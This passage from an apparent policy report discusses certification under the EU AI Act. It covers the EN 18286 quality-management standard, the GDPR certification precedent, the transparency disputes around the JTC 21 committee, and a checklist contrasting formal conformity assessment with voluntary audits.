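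Separate annexes to the draft of EN 18286 match its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. A provider certified to either standard can still reuse its document control, internal audits and management reviews, and concentrate on what is missing, such as a strategy for regulatory compliance or monitoring after sale. An auditor should accept the existing records as evidence for the matching clauses and test the rest from scratch.

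### The GDPR precedent

The AI Act has no procedure for approving private criteria. The GDPR has had one since it began to apply in May 2018. (The procedure is in the GDPR's Article 42, which has nothing to do with Article 42 of the AI Act.)

After a scheme owner submits its criteria to a national authority, the European Data Protection Board has eight weeks to give its opinion and can extend this by six. The national authority can then approve the criteria for its own country. The Board must approve the criteria for a seal valid across the EU. Certifiers need separate accreditation, and a certificate lasts at most three years.

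A company certified against approved criteria remains fully responsible for complying with the GDPR, and data protection authorities can still investigate it. But the company can use the certificate to help demonstrate compliance with several of the law's duties, and an authority must take certification into account when it decides on a fine. The certificate therefore has less legal weight than a presumption of conformity, but considerably more than a private AI Act certificate.

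The procedure has been slow. Luxembourg adopted the first national scheme, GDPR-CARPA, in May 2022, four years after the GDPR began to apply. Its regulator had written the criteria itself. The Board approved the first European seal, Europrivacy, in October 2022. In a later opinion, the Board required 26 changes to a German scheme, which suggests that it still reviews criteria closely.

The United Kingdom kept the same procedure after leaving the EU, but without the European Board. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), approved the first three sets of criteria in August 2021. They covered the disposal of computer equipment, age checks, and online services for children. Their narrow scope presumably made approval easier, since criteria for wiping hard drives are easier to judge than criteria for every use of AI with personal data.

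ForHumanity took the more ambitious course and submitted a scheme for AI systems under the UK GDPR to the ICO. There appears to be no public record that the ICO approved it or that either side ended the process. The lack of a recorded decision doesn't prove that the criteria are poor, since the ICO may not have had time to reach one. But ForHumanity cannot present the scheme as regulator-approved, and submitting it, like holding a seat in JTC 21, is only weak evidence that the criteria are good.

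A similar provision in the AI Act would be worthwhile. The AI Office could approve private criteria for named articles and uses, starting with one or two that harmonised standards will not cover in detail, such as hiring software. Approval should require the scheme owner to publish the criteria, and should expire when the Commission cites a standard on the same subject. The main objection is staffing. National authorities for the AI Act are already late, and an approval procedure that takes four years would be no help before the end of 2027.

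### Should private bodies write the rules?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, thinks private bodies already have too much power over the AI Act. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot find out who the experts work for. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to disclose their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

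The Commission defends industry's central role on the grounds that companies have the expertise to turn legal requirements into technical specifications and are the main users of the standards. It adds that more than half the experts in a survey of the committee were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities.

That figure is weak evidence. According to ETUC, 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered the survey. If the other 49 all worked for industry, the groups the Commission lists could make up as little as 38 per cent of the committee. "Independent" may also include consultants with industrial clients. The Commission cannot check, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. A headcount also does not measure influence, since an employee whose company pays for a year of standards work can read and redraft far more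 than a volunteer.

The trade unions' experience supports this point. In slides for a seminar that CEN-CENELEC (2026) held in January, ETUC complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. ETUC has a formal right to give an opinion, which it described as having "limited teeth". The national bodies hold the votes, and ETUC does not have the 34 experts it would need to send one to each. The Commission gives it an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not just AI, or about €11,000 per country.

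Small firms have done better, as their representative, Small Business Standards, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Outsiders with enough money and persistence can evidently reach important positions.

Access to the text is another grievance. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft on risk management, so anyone who wants to comment may first have to buy it. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that this covers standards it has cited, which should now include EN 18286. It maintains that drafts and minutes remain confidential because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, so the public gains a right to read a standard only after the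 chance to change it has passed.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on whether it could legally require more openness. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent.

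Companies' expertise is a good reason to include them, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs the experts, and publishing affiliations would take almost no effort. Speed is a more serious concern. JTC 21 needed more than five years to get its first AI Act standard cited, and the emergency measures of October 2025 saved time partly by giving a few established experts more control over the text. An open process with 1,288 comments is slow largely because so many people can comment, which is also much of what makes it legitimate.

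ForHumanity's process is easier to enter than JTC 21's but has different faults. No national bodies vote on the criteria, no public authority reviews them, and the AI Act catalogue remains unpublished. Giving such criteria legal force directly would therefore make the problem worse. If legislators want to use private expertise, they should require published criteria, disclosed interests, a public comment period and a regulator's review from ForHumanity, Fraunhofer and TÜV AUSTRIA alike.

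### A checklist for two kinds of sufficiency

Private criteria can be enough for an employer that wants an outside opinion on the ranking tool but not for the provider's declaration of conformity. The reverse is also possible, because internal control does not require an independent auditor or a published method. Anyone who relies on private criteria should first decide which purpose the criteria must serve.

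| Condition | For conformity assessment | For a voluntary external audit |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria cover every applicable requirement in Articles 8 to 15 and Article 17 | Necessary | Not necessary, if the report names what it leaves out |
| Each criterion shows its legal source, and extra duties carry a label | Needed to prove that nothing is missing | Needed so that buyers can tell a breach of law from a breach of the scheme |
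| Where a cited standard exists, the provider follows it or documents why its own solution satisfies the Act | Necessary | Optional |
| The technical file describes the private criteria used and why they were adequate | Necessary where no harmonised standard was applied | Optional |
| The provider fixes metrics and pass marks before testing, with reasons | Necessary under Article 9 | Necessary for a credible result |
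| A notified body assesses the system | Necessary for biometric systems until standards or common specifications cover the requirements and the provider applies them in full | Not necessary |
| The auditor is competent and independent | Not necessary under internal control; necessary for a notified body | Necessary |
| The auditor may choose samples and test the system | A legal power of notified bodies, within limits | Necessary, and the contract must grant it |
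| Buyers can read the criteria and the scope of the audit | Not necessary, but authorities must be able to see the documentation | Necessary |
| Trials show that auditors agree and find planted defects | Not a legal condition, but useful if an authority challenges the method | Necessary before anyone relies heavily on the certificate |
| An accredited certifier issues the certificate | Not necessary under internal control | Desirable |
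| The provider signs the EU declaration and attaches the CE marking | Necessary | Irrelevant, and the certificate should state that it replaces neither |
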